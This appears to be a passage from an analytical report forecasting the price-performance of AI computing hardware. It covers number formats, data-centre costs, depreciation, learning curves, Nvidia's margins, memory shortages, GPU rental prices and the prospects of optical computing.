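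| Matrix instructions | 12.5-fold | About 1.1-fold | Almost used up |
| Sparsity | 2-fold | Up to 2-fold for suitable models | Once, if at all |
| Chips wired for one model | No long record | Large, while the model stays in use | Once, for that workload |
| Memory, packaging and links | Bandwidth up 4-fold, 2020–2024 | About 1.5-fold through utilisation | Once; further progress mostly keeps pace with arithmetic |
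| Better circuits, layouts and data movement | 13% to 14% a year | About 10% a year | Repeatable |

The estimates below combine the repeatable rate with one move to shorter numbers. They leave out any rise in utilisation, as well as sparsity and single-model chips, which many buyers won't be able to use. The low case assumes that the largest runs stay at 8 bits. After 2036, the repeatable rate halves in every case because of the accelerator wall.

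| Case | Repeatable gain until 2036 | Shorter numbers | Gain by end of 2036 | Gain by end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% a year | 2-fold | 3.3-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Central | 10% a year | 3-fold | 7.8-fold | 12.7-fold |
| High | 14% a year | 4.5-fold | 17-fold | 33-fold |

The central 20-year figure is about twice the factor of 6 that Cotra allowed for chip design, which also included low precision.

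Treating the one-time part as a trend would greatly overstate future gains. Suppose buyers make the whole threefold move to 4 bits within four years, while transistors and repeatable design gains add 20% a year. Price-performance then appears to grow by 58% a year, which would mean a 96-fold gain over ten years. The correct figure is about 18-fold, since the threefold gain happens only once. Extending Dally's own trend gives an even less plausible result. Numbers shrank from 32 bits to 4 in twelve years, so another twelve years at that pace would leave half a bit for each number.

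The 35% baseline contains a milder form of the same mistake, because it still includes a fivefold gain from tensor cores, worth about 9% a year. Extending that rate for ten years multiplies the forecast gain by 2.4. Without it, the baseline's 20-fold gain falls to about 8-fold. The central estimates for transistors and chip design together give about a 6-fold gain at a fixed number format.

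## Estimating price falls once innovation slows

In the central estimates for transistors and chip design, hardware improves by only about 7% a year after 2036. The price of computation could fall faster than that for a while, because chip makers would not have to pay for a new generation every year or two and buyers would not have to upgrade as often. These savings would probably lower the price by a further factor of about 1.5 over ten years, whereas Cotra allowed for a factor of eight.

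### Three ways a slowdown could lower prices

Cotra's eightfold gain consists of three factors of about 2. One comes from longer product runs and another from longer service lives. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the third as a combination of larger volumes, greater specialisation and more intense optimisation. A four-part forecast already counts specialisation as chip design, so the rest of this factor is mostly learning, which means manufacturers find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it.

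Only some of these savings are economies of scale in the economists' sense. Longer product runs qualify only partly, since they raise the total output of one design without raising output per year. Longer service lives are unrelated to scale. Learning depends on the industry's cumulative output, so it continues even if yearly output stays flat. The distinction matters because a slowdown may also reduce sales, which would eliminate only some of these savings.

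The saving from longer product runs is easy to overestimate. For a single chip design,

cost per chip = cost of making one more chip + development cost ÷ number of chips sold

Dally estimates that a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years to develop, which comes to $1.2 billion if a person-year costs $400,000. If the maker sells five million chips of that design, development adds $240 to the cost of each. Selling the design for twice as long at the same yearly rate would save $120 per chip, or 0.4% of a $30,000 price. Even if software, testing and abandoned designs make development ten times as expensive, the saving is only 4%.

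Paid-off factories wouldn't lower the price much either. The silicon in an H100 costs about $450 to $680. If half of that pays for the factory and its equipment, a factory that has fully paid for itself saves the buyer at most $340, or about 1% of the price. Paid-off memory and packaging plants would save some more, but for the price to halve, most of the cut would have to come from the seller's profit.

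Chip makers pay for development out of the gap between price and production cost. So a forecaster who halves the price because development costs less per chip, and later also lowers the profit margin, counts the same saving twice. It is simpler to include this saving only in the estimate of margins.

### Three halvings with an electricity bill

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and draws 0.8 kilowatts around the clock. At $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $841 a year. The chip does the same amount of work every year, so the price of computation changes in proportion to the total yearly cost.

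| Assumption | Hardware per year | Electricity per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 chip, kept four years | $7,500 | $841 | $8,341 |
| Same chip, kept eight years | $3,750 | $841 | $4,591 |
| Price halved to $15,000 | $1,875 | $841 | $2,716 |
| Price halved again to $7,500 | $938 | $841 | $1,779 |

Three halvings make the hardware eight times cheaper, but computation becomes only 4.7 times cheaper, and electricity's share of the total cost rises from 10% to 47%. Further cuts in the hardware price would help less and less, and even a free chip would make computation only 9.9 times cheaper than at the start. If an H100 and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts, as assumed earlier, the three halvings make computation 3.8 times cheaper.

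The example leaves out interest. If the owner pays 10% a year for capital, keeping a chip for eight years instead of four cuts the yearly hardware cost by 41%, not 50%.

### Buildings cost more than electricity

Buildings and their equipment are a bigger obstacle to price falls than the energy costs Heim pointed to, at least by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI modelled a data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia's GB200 servers. The total cost is $8.5 billion a year, and servers account for 60% of it. *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost at $38 billion and the yearly running costs at $0.9 billion.

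The model converts up-front costs into yearly costs at 24% for servers and networking and 13% for buildings. Those rates and the total imply that roughly $24 billion of the $38 billion is spent on servers and networking. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year at Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the last column, servers and networking cost one-eighth as much and everything else is unchanged.

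| Cost | Billion dollars a year | With hardware eight times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other running costs | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 8.5 | 3.4 |

The total falls only 2.5-fold. A separate estimate by the research firm Bernstein supports the large share for buildings. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Bernstein puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the up-front cost, compared with the 36% that the split above implies for everything except servers and networking.

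Most of these other costs depend on how much power the chips draw. At $2.7 billion per gigawatt per year, a free H100 would still cost about 40 cents an hour to house and run, a little under a fifth of the past year's average rent of $2.26 an hour. At today's energy efficiency, free chips could therefore make computation at most 5.6 times cheaper, well below the 15-fold limit if electricity were the only other cost. Only more energy-efficient chips could raise this limit much, and a slowdown in innovation would also slow improvements in efficiency.

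Owners could save some money by using the buildings for longer. Amazon puts the useful life of data centres at more than 30 years, and that of chips and servers at five to six. Spreading all the building costs over 30 years at 8% interest would cut them from $1.8 billion a year to about $1.2 billion. But the cooling and power equipment may wear out well before the building itself.

### When does a chip become obsolete?

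A working chip becomes obsolete when its owner could buy and run new hardware for less than it costs just to keep the old chip going. If new hardware improves at a steady rate, that happens after

years = ln(full yearly cost of a new chip ÷ yearly running cost of the old one) ÷ ln(1 + yearly improvement)

The earlier guesses for an H100 were a full cost of $13,300 a year and running costs of $3,000 a year. With those figures, the chip is worth running for about five years at the baseline improvement of 35% a year, and about 22 years at 7%, though worn-out parts would probably force the owner to replace it long before then. An owner who is short of electricity may retire a chip earlier to free power for a better one, and an owner who can't get new chips will keep the old ones longer.

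The history of ordinary servers fits this reasoning. Since CPU progress slowed, large cloud companies have lengthened the lives they assume for their servers. These were commonly three or four years and are now five or six (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). But the companies have another motive, because a longer assumed life raises reported profits.

The assumed life sets a company's depreciation, the part of a purchase that it counts as an expense each year. The investor Michael Burry called the longer lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

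Companies with similar equipment have changed its assumed life in opposite directions. Amazon lengthened the assumed life of its servers from five to six years in 2024, then returned some of its equipment to five years in 2025. The *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its annual report attribute the second change to faster technological development, particularly in AI. *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings* (Usvyatsky, 2025) reports that Amazon expected this change to reduce its 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion. Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years in the same reporting season. *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres in July 2026.

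Cooper is not persuaded that anyone is cheating. Each company is supposed to estimate how long it will use its own equipment, so two companies with different replacement plans can both be right. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also deduct the expected resale price from the amount it depreciates, which narrows the gap in yearly charges. A company that overestimates how long it will use equipment eventually has to record the shortfall. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million when it retired some equipment early. Cooper sees a bigger problem in US accounting rules, which don't require companies to depreciate the parts of a large asset separately. Depreciation charges in the first years of an AI data centre may therefore be too low even when companies estimate honestly.

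None of these accounting lives is quite right for a price forecast. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) points out that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs, and suggests several ways to value it. The most useful one here is replacement value, the cost today of buying the same amount of useful work. If price-performance grows by 35% a year, replacement value falls by 26% a year, so a three-year-old chip has lost about 60% of its value regardless of how the accounts depreciate it.

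The dispute suggests that buyers have already made part of Cotra's saving. In Epoch AI's model, the data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The model's own assumed lifespan gives $8.5 billion, which already includes most of that saving. Extending the lifespan from there to seven years saves only 18%. Owners who already expect a chip to last five or six years would need to keep it for ten or more to double its life.

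### What learning curves predict

Wright's law is the usual way to estimate savings from learning. It makes cost proportional to (cumulative production)^ω, where ω is negative, so each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* estimates ω for 51 products, including these:

| Product | ω | Fall in cost per doubling |
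|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.68 | 38% |
| Solar panels | −0.38 | 23% |
| Black-and-white televisions | −0.37 | 23% |
| Primary aluminium | −0.21 | 13% |
| Wind turbines | −0.07 | 5% |

The figures for transistors and memory are wrong for this purpose because they measure the cost of one transistor or one unit of memory. They include the effect of decades of shrinking components, which may not continue after innovation slows. Solar panels and televisions are closer to a product that changes slowly, and their figures suggest a price fall of about 20% per doubling of cumulative production.

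The next step is to estimate how many times cumulative production will double. Suppose chip output has been growing by 20% a year and then levels off. Cumulative production is then about five times yearly output, and ten more years at the same output triple it. Tripling is 1.6 doublings, so costs fall by 30%.

Learning could lower costs more if today's boom stopped suddenly. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of the year. If the industry kept adding as much capacity each year as it did in 2025, the total would grow 7.7-fold in ten years. That is 2.9 doublings, which would reduce cost by 48%. But growth in capacity overstates growth in manufacturing experience, because part of it came from better chips rather than more chips.

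A mature technology can keep getting cheaper. Ammonia, for instance, became about 7% cheaper a year over 13 years, while its output grew by about 10% a year. But prices can also rise for years. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) notes that solar electricity became more expensive in the years before 2009 because materials did. Industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived, and solar panels did later become much cheaper.

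Computer components have had larger price reversals. Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, a financial newsletter, reports that DRAM prices rose tenfold in a year, even though DRAM is one of the products the industry has the most experience making. Paid-off factories don't guarantee cheaper wafers either. 董静 reports that TSMC may raise prices by 10% to 15% on all its process nodes, including old ones that no longer need much development.

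### If sales fall or sellers keep the savings

Makers sell fewer chips when each chip lasts longer. A fleet of 20 million chips needs five million replacements a year if each chip lasts four years, and 2.5 million if each lasts eight. If makers also keep each design in production for four years instead of two, they sell ten million chips of that design either way. The development cost per chip then doesn't change, so Cotra's first two factors amount to a single saving unless the fleet keeps growing.

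An end to growth would reduce sales far more than longer hardware lifetimes would. If buyers had stopped expanding at the end of 2025 and replaced only a fifth of their capacity each year, yearly sales of computing capacity would have dropped by 70%. Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production, which would keep growing after such a drop, so costs would still fall, but more slowly. Goddard's law, a rival rule, ties cost to yearly output and attributes all progress to economies of scale. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of yearly output, a 70% drop in sales would raise costs by 47%.

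Nagy and colleagues tested both rules against the records of 62 technologies. Wright's law did best overall. Goddard's law was worse at short-range forecasts, but not dramatically, which suggests that yearly output matters too. Very few of the technologies ever had a large fall in production, so the data are of little help in predicting prices after one. Computing might also avoid such a fall, since people could find new uses for it as it gets cheaper, which would keep sales up.

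When costs fall, the maker may keep the savings as profit. Development money is already spent by the time a chip goes on sale, so a seller without close rivals has no reason to cut the price just because that money is spread over more units. The learning-curve studies don't show how much of the savings reaches buyers, because many of their data series track prices, which combine production costs with profit.

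A slowdown would, however, make it harder for a dominant seller to keep prices high. Rivals would have years to catch up with a design that barely changes, and today's large margins would attract them. If used chips were almost as good as new ones, buyers would also have less reason to pay a premium for new chips. Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, so used chips currently put little pressure on prices.

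### How much to add to the forecast

The estimates below start from Epoch AI's $8.5 billion and assume that chips currently last five years and that the interest rate is 8%. They leave out any fall in profit margins. The low case assumes that lower sales cancel all the savings from learning. The central case uses the 30% fall in cost from 1.6 doublings, and the high case uses the fall after a sudden halt, rounded up to 50%. Only the high case spreads building costs over 30 years. The central and high cases assume that sellers cut prices by the same percentage as their costs fall.

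| Case | Service life | Fall in hardware price | Yearly cost of 1 gigawatt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 years | None | $7.7 billion | 1.1-fold |
| Central | 8 years | 30% | $5.5 billion | 1.5-fold |
| High | 10 years | 50% | $3.8 billion | 2.2-fold |

If chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient before the slowdown, buildings and electricity will already make up a larger share of the total cost by then, and all three gains will be smaller.

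The gains arrive over about ten years, starting from the slowdown. If the slowdown comes in 2036, the central date, a forecast for the end of that year should include none of the gains, and a forecast for 2046 should include the full central estimate of 1.5-fold. If the slowdown comes in 2031, about 1.2-fold of that gain will have arrived by 2036, but the chips themselves will have improved more slowly for five years.

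## Allowing for profit margins, memory costs and shortages

Heim's four sources cover what computation costs to produce and how much work the hardware does. Buyers pay a market price, which also includes sellers' profits and can rise even while the technology improves. A price forecast therefore needs a separate term for margins. Over the next ten years, changes in margins will probably add a gain of about 1.5-fold, but they could also cause a small loss.

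### What a margin does to the price

Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after the cost of producing the item, so

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $7,500 to make sells for $30,000 at a 75% margin and for $15,000 at 50%. That fall in margin halves the price without any technical progress, the same reduction as 2.3 years of progress at the 35% baseline. Small changes in margin affect the price most when the margin is already high. Going from 50% to 55% adds about $1,700 to the price of this chip, while going from 75% to 80% adds $7,500.

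Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in 93% of its revenue, so the company-wide figure is a fair guide to the margin on its AI hardware. Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing.

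Nvidia's margin can fall without its chips getting cheaper. If its prices stay the same, a fall from 74.8% to 71.5% means that its production costs have risen by 13%. Nvidia would have to charge 13% more to restore the old margin. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have already led the company to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins around February 2027.

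Nvidia's accounts also show that eliminating its profit could make its hardware at most three times cheaper. In the October quarter it took in $115.8 billion and spent about $29 billion on production and $9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include research. It could have charged a third as much for the same products and still broken even, at a gross margin of 24%.

Nvidia doesn't publish what each chip costs to make, but server prices allow a rough estimate. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026), a blog post from the GPU rental company Akash, quotes estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley. A rack of 72 GB300 chips is priced at about $3.99 million, and the GPUs make up 63% of that, or about $35,000 each. The price per GPU rises to about $55,000 in the next generation, Vera Rubin. At a 75% margin, the two chips would cost roughly $8,700 and $13,800 to make. A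 Rubin rack is priced at $7.8 million, so it has to do almost twice as much work as a GB300 rack before price-performance improves.

### Chips that firms design for themselves

If Nvidia's margin is 75%, an equally good chip bought at production cost would offer four times as much performance per dollar. Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 put the performance per dollar of Google's TPU v6e at 2.5 times that of Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1.9 times. Equally good chips would give those ratios if Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners kept margins of about 38% and 53% respectively. The partners may keep less, in which case the chips offer somewhat less performance per dollar of production cost than Nvidia's.

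Only very large buyers can avoid Nvidia's margin this way. A new GPU design might cost $1.2 billion, which adds $1,200 to each chip in a run of a million. In a run of 100,000 it adds $12,000, more than the $7,500 production cost in the example above. Even Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which all have chip programmes, still depend on Nvidia for their data centres, according to *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Fortune. Their own chips also need memory from the same three suppliers as Nvidia's.

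The industry's average price of computing can still fall as these programmes grow, even if no seller cuts a price. If half of all spending moved from Nvidia's chips to chips with 2.5 times the performance per dollar, average performance per dollar would rise 1.75-fold. That gain belongs in the margin term, not under chip design. A developer who has to buy or rent on the open market gets little of it.

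### Memory costs

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the share for the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13% to 14%. Memory's share in late 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every component's cost were at the extreme of its estimated range.

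Much of this increase reflects larger memories. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in the older H200. For the B200, which has up to 192 gigabytes, teardown estimates in Wing VC's *The AI Memory Stack*, an investor's blog post, put HBM at about half the manufacturing cost. A forecaster who attributes the whole rise from 52% to 63% to higher memory prices will overestimate how much of it can reverse.

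Memory is nevertheless scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how a shortage of advanced packaging, which joins the dies to the memory, gave way to a shortage of HBM. Chip designers could not get enough packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025 and that shortage eased, but by then the designers were using nearly all the world's HBM. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and capacity for advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Making more HBM also reduces the supply of ordinary memory, because HBM takes about four times the wafer area for the same capacity, as Narahari notes.

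Nvidia's production costs include the memory maker's profit, so part of the cost increase during a memory shortage is a rise in the memory maker's margin. How much of the increase buyers pay depends on how Nvidia sets its prices. Suppose memory makes up 63% of the chip's $7,500 production cost and the price of memory doubles, as some industry estimates suggest for 2027. The chip then costs $12,225 to make.

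| How Nvidia responds | Chip price | Change from $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on only the extra cost | $34,725 | +16% |
| Keeps its 75% margin | $48,900 | +63% |

The same choice matters when memory gets cheaper. If memory's price halves, the buyer saves 8% if Nvidia passes on only the dollars saved, and 32% if it keeps the same percentage margin.

### The rental market in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 AI chips were also scarce, and H100 rents then fell for two years as supply caught up. The price history from SemiAnalysis gives the middle half of the prices in its survey of one-year contracts:

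| Period | One-year H100 rent, per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint fell 44%, from $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rebound to demand for AI agents, image and video generation and open-weight models, and says memory costs made it worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of server memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen. In response, some cloud companies delayed or dropped purchases, which kept new supply off the market while demand was growing.

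Bloomberg reported on 22 August that prices of servers with Nvidia's chips would rise further from early 2027, by more than 15% "in many cases", because of memory costs. Later accounts, including Narahari's, say that Nvidia told its customers this, but Bloomberg reported that the customers heard it from the companies that build servers under contract, and that Nvidia did not comment. A 15% rise cancels about five and a half months of progress at the baseline rate. It raises rents by less than 15%, since servers account for only about 60% of the yearly cost of a data centre.

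Reports from late November and early December give conflicting evidence about whether chips were in short supply. Spot rents for the B200 were 28% higher than in May and, according to 钛媒体, had risen much faster than rents for the H100 and A100. But the newsletter post *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) describes SpaceX cutting its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11 and Anthropic handing back chips. Brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented. On 1 December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026).

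Timing could explain much of the conflict. If B200 rents had risen 40% by October and then dropped 9%, they would still be 28% above their May level in November. Kress was also talking about orders for new systems, while the brokers deal in capacity that developers already hold. Kress also has an interest in reassuring investors. An index's method can also hide a change in the direction of prices. SemiAnalysis' composite index excludes implausibly large jumps and, when a provider's price is missing, reuses the last one for a while. Contracts that developers sublet privately may not appear in any index.

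Weak prices for AI services are a reason to take the reports of a glut seriously. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) finds that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Customers used more AI, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. Developers pay GPU rents from customer revenue or investors' money, so they can't keep paying more per chip indefinitely unless each chip also earns more.

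### Why rents rose while chips became better value

The dates explain part of this puzzle. Epoch AI's series on purchases ends in December 2025, when the midpoint of one-year H100 rents was still about $1.73. Nearly all of the 40% rise came in the next three months, when server prices were rising too.

The two prices also cover different things. A buyer pays for a chip that arrives some months later and provides about five years of use, while a renter pays for capacity that exists now. New chips normally limit the rent on old ones. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so a renter who can choose freely should pay at most 1/2.3 of the B200 rent for an H100. According to SemiAnalysis' composite indexes, a B200 rented for $3.68 an hour in April 2026, which would cap the H100 rent at $1.60. But an H100 had rented for $2.80 the month before, 75% above the cap.

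Renters paid that much because they could not get the better chip. Cloud companies had booked out all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some training jobs also ran about as cheaply on H100s, so the cap is only approximate.

Forecasters can use this comparison as a simple test for a shortage. In August, median advertised prices were $6.22 for the B200 and $3.38 for the H100, according to figures Narahari cites from the research firm AIMultiple. The H100 was then 25% above its cap of $2.70. The figures come from different indexes, but they suggest that the shortage had moved towards the newest chips.

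In a glut, rents can fall far below the level needed to pay for new capacity. An owner who has already paid for a chip earns something as long as the rent covers its running costs, which were $3,000 a year in the earlier H100 example, or about 40 cents per rented hour. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers could add to a glut, because much of that supply may arrive even if demand disappoints. Those commitments rose in one quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, which is about 13 times what Nvidia spent on production that quarter.

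### When to expect margins to fall

For a forecast of one or two years, the safest assumption is that margins and memory prices stay at today's levels. New memory plants take time to build, and server makers have already announced prices for early 2027. Rents can change direction faster, so even a short forecast needs a wide range for them.

A ten-year forecast should assume that shortages end, though others may follow. H100 rents fell for two years after the 2023 shortage, and the packaging shortage eased once TSMC expanded. Neither case proves that the memory shortage will also end, but high profits give all three memory makers a reason to build more capacity.

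Nvidia's high margin may last much longer than the shortage. It was already 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025, when one-year H100 rents were near their lowest, so an end to high rents would not be enough to bring it down. A forecaster should expect a lasting fall only if buyers have alternatives, such as rival chips that run the same software well, or in-house chips that their designers also sell to outsiders. A slowdown in innovation would make such alternatives more likely.

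The estimates below start from the past year's average H100 rent of $2.26 an hour and the earlier guess that an owner's full cost is $1.78 an hour. They change only the chip's margin, the price of hardware and the extra rent that owners can charge in a shortage. The future margins are judgements, since no past case closely resembles Nvidia's.

| Case | By end of 2036 | Gain | By end of 2046 | Gain |
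|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75% margin, hardware 15% dearer, another shortage | 0.9-fold | Same | 0.9-fold |
| Central | 65% margin, no shortage | 1.5-fold | 50% margin, no shortage | 1.7-fold |
| High | 50% margin, no shortage | 1.7-fold | 40% margin, no shortage | 1.8-fold |

In the central case for 2036, the chip's price falls from $26,000 to $18,600 and the owner's cost falls from $1.78 to $1.52 an hour. Most of the gain comes from rental prices falling back to owners' costs, so it depends heavily on the $1.78 figure. If real costs are 10% higher throughout, the gain is only about 1.35-fold. A forecaster who starts from purchase prices has no shortage premium to remove and should use about 1.2-fold instead.

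These gains happen once, like the move to 4-bit numbers. They already include any saving from longer product runs.

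## Testing whether a new paradigm can compete: optical computing

Optical computing, which uses light for arithmetic, will probably add nothing to price-performance by 2036. The prototypes of 2025 and 2026 can run real neural networks, but they do far less arithmetic than a GPU. The most capable, Lightmatter's, also does less arithmetic per watt.

### How often has the paradigm changed?

The popular history of computing, which Heim reproduces, has five paradigms: mechanical devices, relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. An integrated circuit is many transistors on one chip, so under the sorting rule used here the last two are one paradigm, which leaves three changes since 1900. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) dates the start of relay computers to 1939, vacuum tube computers to 1942 and transistor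 computers to 1956. Nothing has replaced the transistor in the 70 years since.

These few cases support different base rates. Three changes in 126 years is one every 42 years, which gives a 21% chance of another within ten years if changes come at random. Counting integrated circuits as a fourth change raises the chance to 27%. Applying Laplace's rule of succession, (changes + 1) ÷ (decades + 2), to only the seven decades since 1956 gives 11%. All three changes came within 17 years, and none of the displaced technologies had an industry the size of today's chip industry behind it.

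A new paradigm doesn't necessarily make prices fall faster. In Nordhaus's data, the price of computing fell about 36% a year from 1945 to 1955 and 35% a year in the next decade, when transistors replaced tubes. It fell fastest, at 52% a year, between 1985 and 1995, without a change of paradigm. The only clear break that coincides with a change of paradigm came around 1944, and before then the price had fallen by less than 1% a year. That break probably explains much of the upward bend in century-long charts of computing power.

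The dates are more useful for judging how long a change takes. The transistor was invented in 1947, it reached computers between 1953 and 1956, and the last tube machine in Nordhaus's sample is from 1961. If a new paradigm takes over by 2036, its basic device probably exists already.

A list of past winners also omits candidates that failed, such as optical computing. McMahon (2023) recounts in *The physics of optical computing* that researchers tried optical hardware for neural networks in the 1980s, but transistors improved too quickly for any alternative to catch up.

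### Six tests for a candidate

Because the base rate is so uncertain, it helps to examine each candidate directly:

1. Does it do the operations that matter? For AI, these are mainly matrix multiplications.
2. What does the whole system cost and consume, including memory and the conversion of signals?
3. Is it accurate enough for the models people want to run?
4. Can manufacturers make it in volume?
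5. Does existing software run on it?
6. Will its lead over transistor chips survive until launch?

Whole-system cost matters because a prototype's headline figure usually covers only part of the job. The rest costs as much as before:

overall gain = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ gain)

Here the share is the fraction of the total cost that the new device affects. If the device reduces half the cost tenfold, the overall gain is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or only about 1.8-fold. Even reducing that half to zero would give only a 2-fold gain.

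Energy savings alone reach this limit quickly. In Epoch AI's model of a 1-gigawatt data centre, electricity, buildings, cooling and power equipment account for $2.4 billion of the $8.5 billion yearly cost. If new chips had the same purchase price and did the same work with a tenth of the power, the $2.4 billion would fall to $0.24 billion, and each dollar would buy 1.3 times as much computation. If memory and networking accounted for half of the power and used as much as before, each dollar would buy 1.15 times as much.

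A lead also shrinks while developers turn a prototype into a product:

lead at launch = lead today ÷ (1 + yearly improvement of transistor chips)^years

| Yearly improvement of transistor chips | Tenfold lead after 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 8.2-fold | 6.7-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 20% | 5.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 35% | 4.1-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.5-fold |
| 49% | 3.0-fold | 0.9-fold | 0.2-fold |

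If conventional chips improve by 49% a year, the rate in Epoch AI's spending-weighted series, a new device's tenfold lead disappears within six years. If they improve by 20% a year, the combined central estimate for transistors and repeatable design gains up to 2036, a 3.3-fold lead remains after six years. Shorter number formats can remove most of the remaining lead. If the original comparison was with 16-bit chips and buyers have since gained threefold by moving to 4 bits, the lead is only 1.1-fold, unless the new device benefits as much from shorter numbers.

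The table assumes that the new design doesn't improve before launch. A young technology may improve quickly in that time, in which case its lead shrinks only by the difference between its rate of improvement and that of transistor chips. New paradigms also have a much better chance once transistor chips improve by only 7% a year, as in the central estimates after 2036. A forecaster who expects transistor progress to slow early should therefore give new paradigms better odds.

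### How light multiplies a matrix

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying a list of input numbers by a grid of weights, called a matrix. An optical computer can represent each input as the brightness of a beam. Passing the beam through an element that transmits a set fraction of the light multiplies the input by that fraction. Several beams fall on one detector, which adds up their brightnesses. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.8 and the elements transmit 40% and 10%, the detector receives 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28. Brightness can't be negative, so some machines use a separate path for negative weights and subtract its result electronically.

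The larger potential gains from optical computing come from doing many operations in parallel and from losing very little energy as light passes through the device. Speed is a smaller advantage. By McMahon's figures, light in a silicon chip travels at about 40% of its speed in a vacuum, compared with about 20% for electrical signals on an ordinary chip.

A grid of N by N elements does N² multiplications in one pass, so the amount of nearly free arithmetic grows quickly with size. But the inputs normally start as digital numbers in electronic memory, and the results have to go back there. Each of the N inputs needs a conversion from digital to analogue, and each of the N outputs needs one in the other direction. To see the effect, suppose that one conversion uses as much energy as 100 electronic multiplications and that the light itself costs nothing:

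| Matrix | Multiplications | Energy of conversions, in multiplications | Optical compared with electronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 times worse |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 12,800 | 3 times worse |
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | Equal |
| 10,000 × 10,000 | 100 million | 2 million | 50 times better |

Real machines also use energy for lasers, memory and control circuits. McMahon thought that, with 2023 electronics, an optical processor would probably need N above 10,000 to have any advantage in speed or energy.

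The machine also has to load N² weights into the optical elements for each new matrix. This takes far more data transfer than loading a new input, so the machine has to use each matrix many times. That is difficult with large language models because they have so many weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* uses 55 billion weights for each token, while a processor with four 128 × 128 grids holds 65,536 at once, so it would have to load new weights about 840,000 times. Each load can serve many users, but the weights still come from the same expensive memory that a GPU needs.

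Analogue signals also pick up noise. McMahon thinks it is difficult for any analogue computer to exceed 10 bits of effective precision. That is usually enough to run a trained neural network, though training one requires more precision. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, a company post from April 2025, adds that the energy used by photonic arithmetic rises at least exponentially with precision. The industry's move towards 4-bit numbers therefore helps optical chips too.

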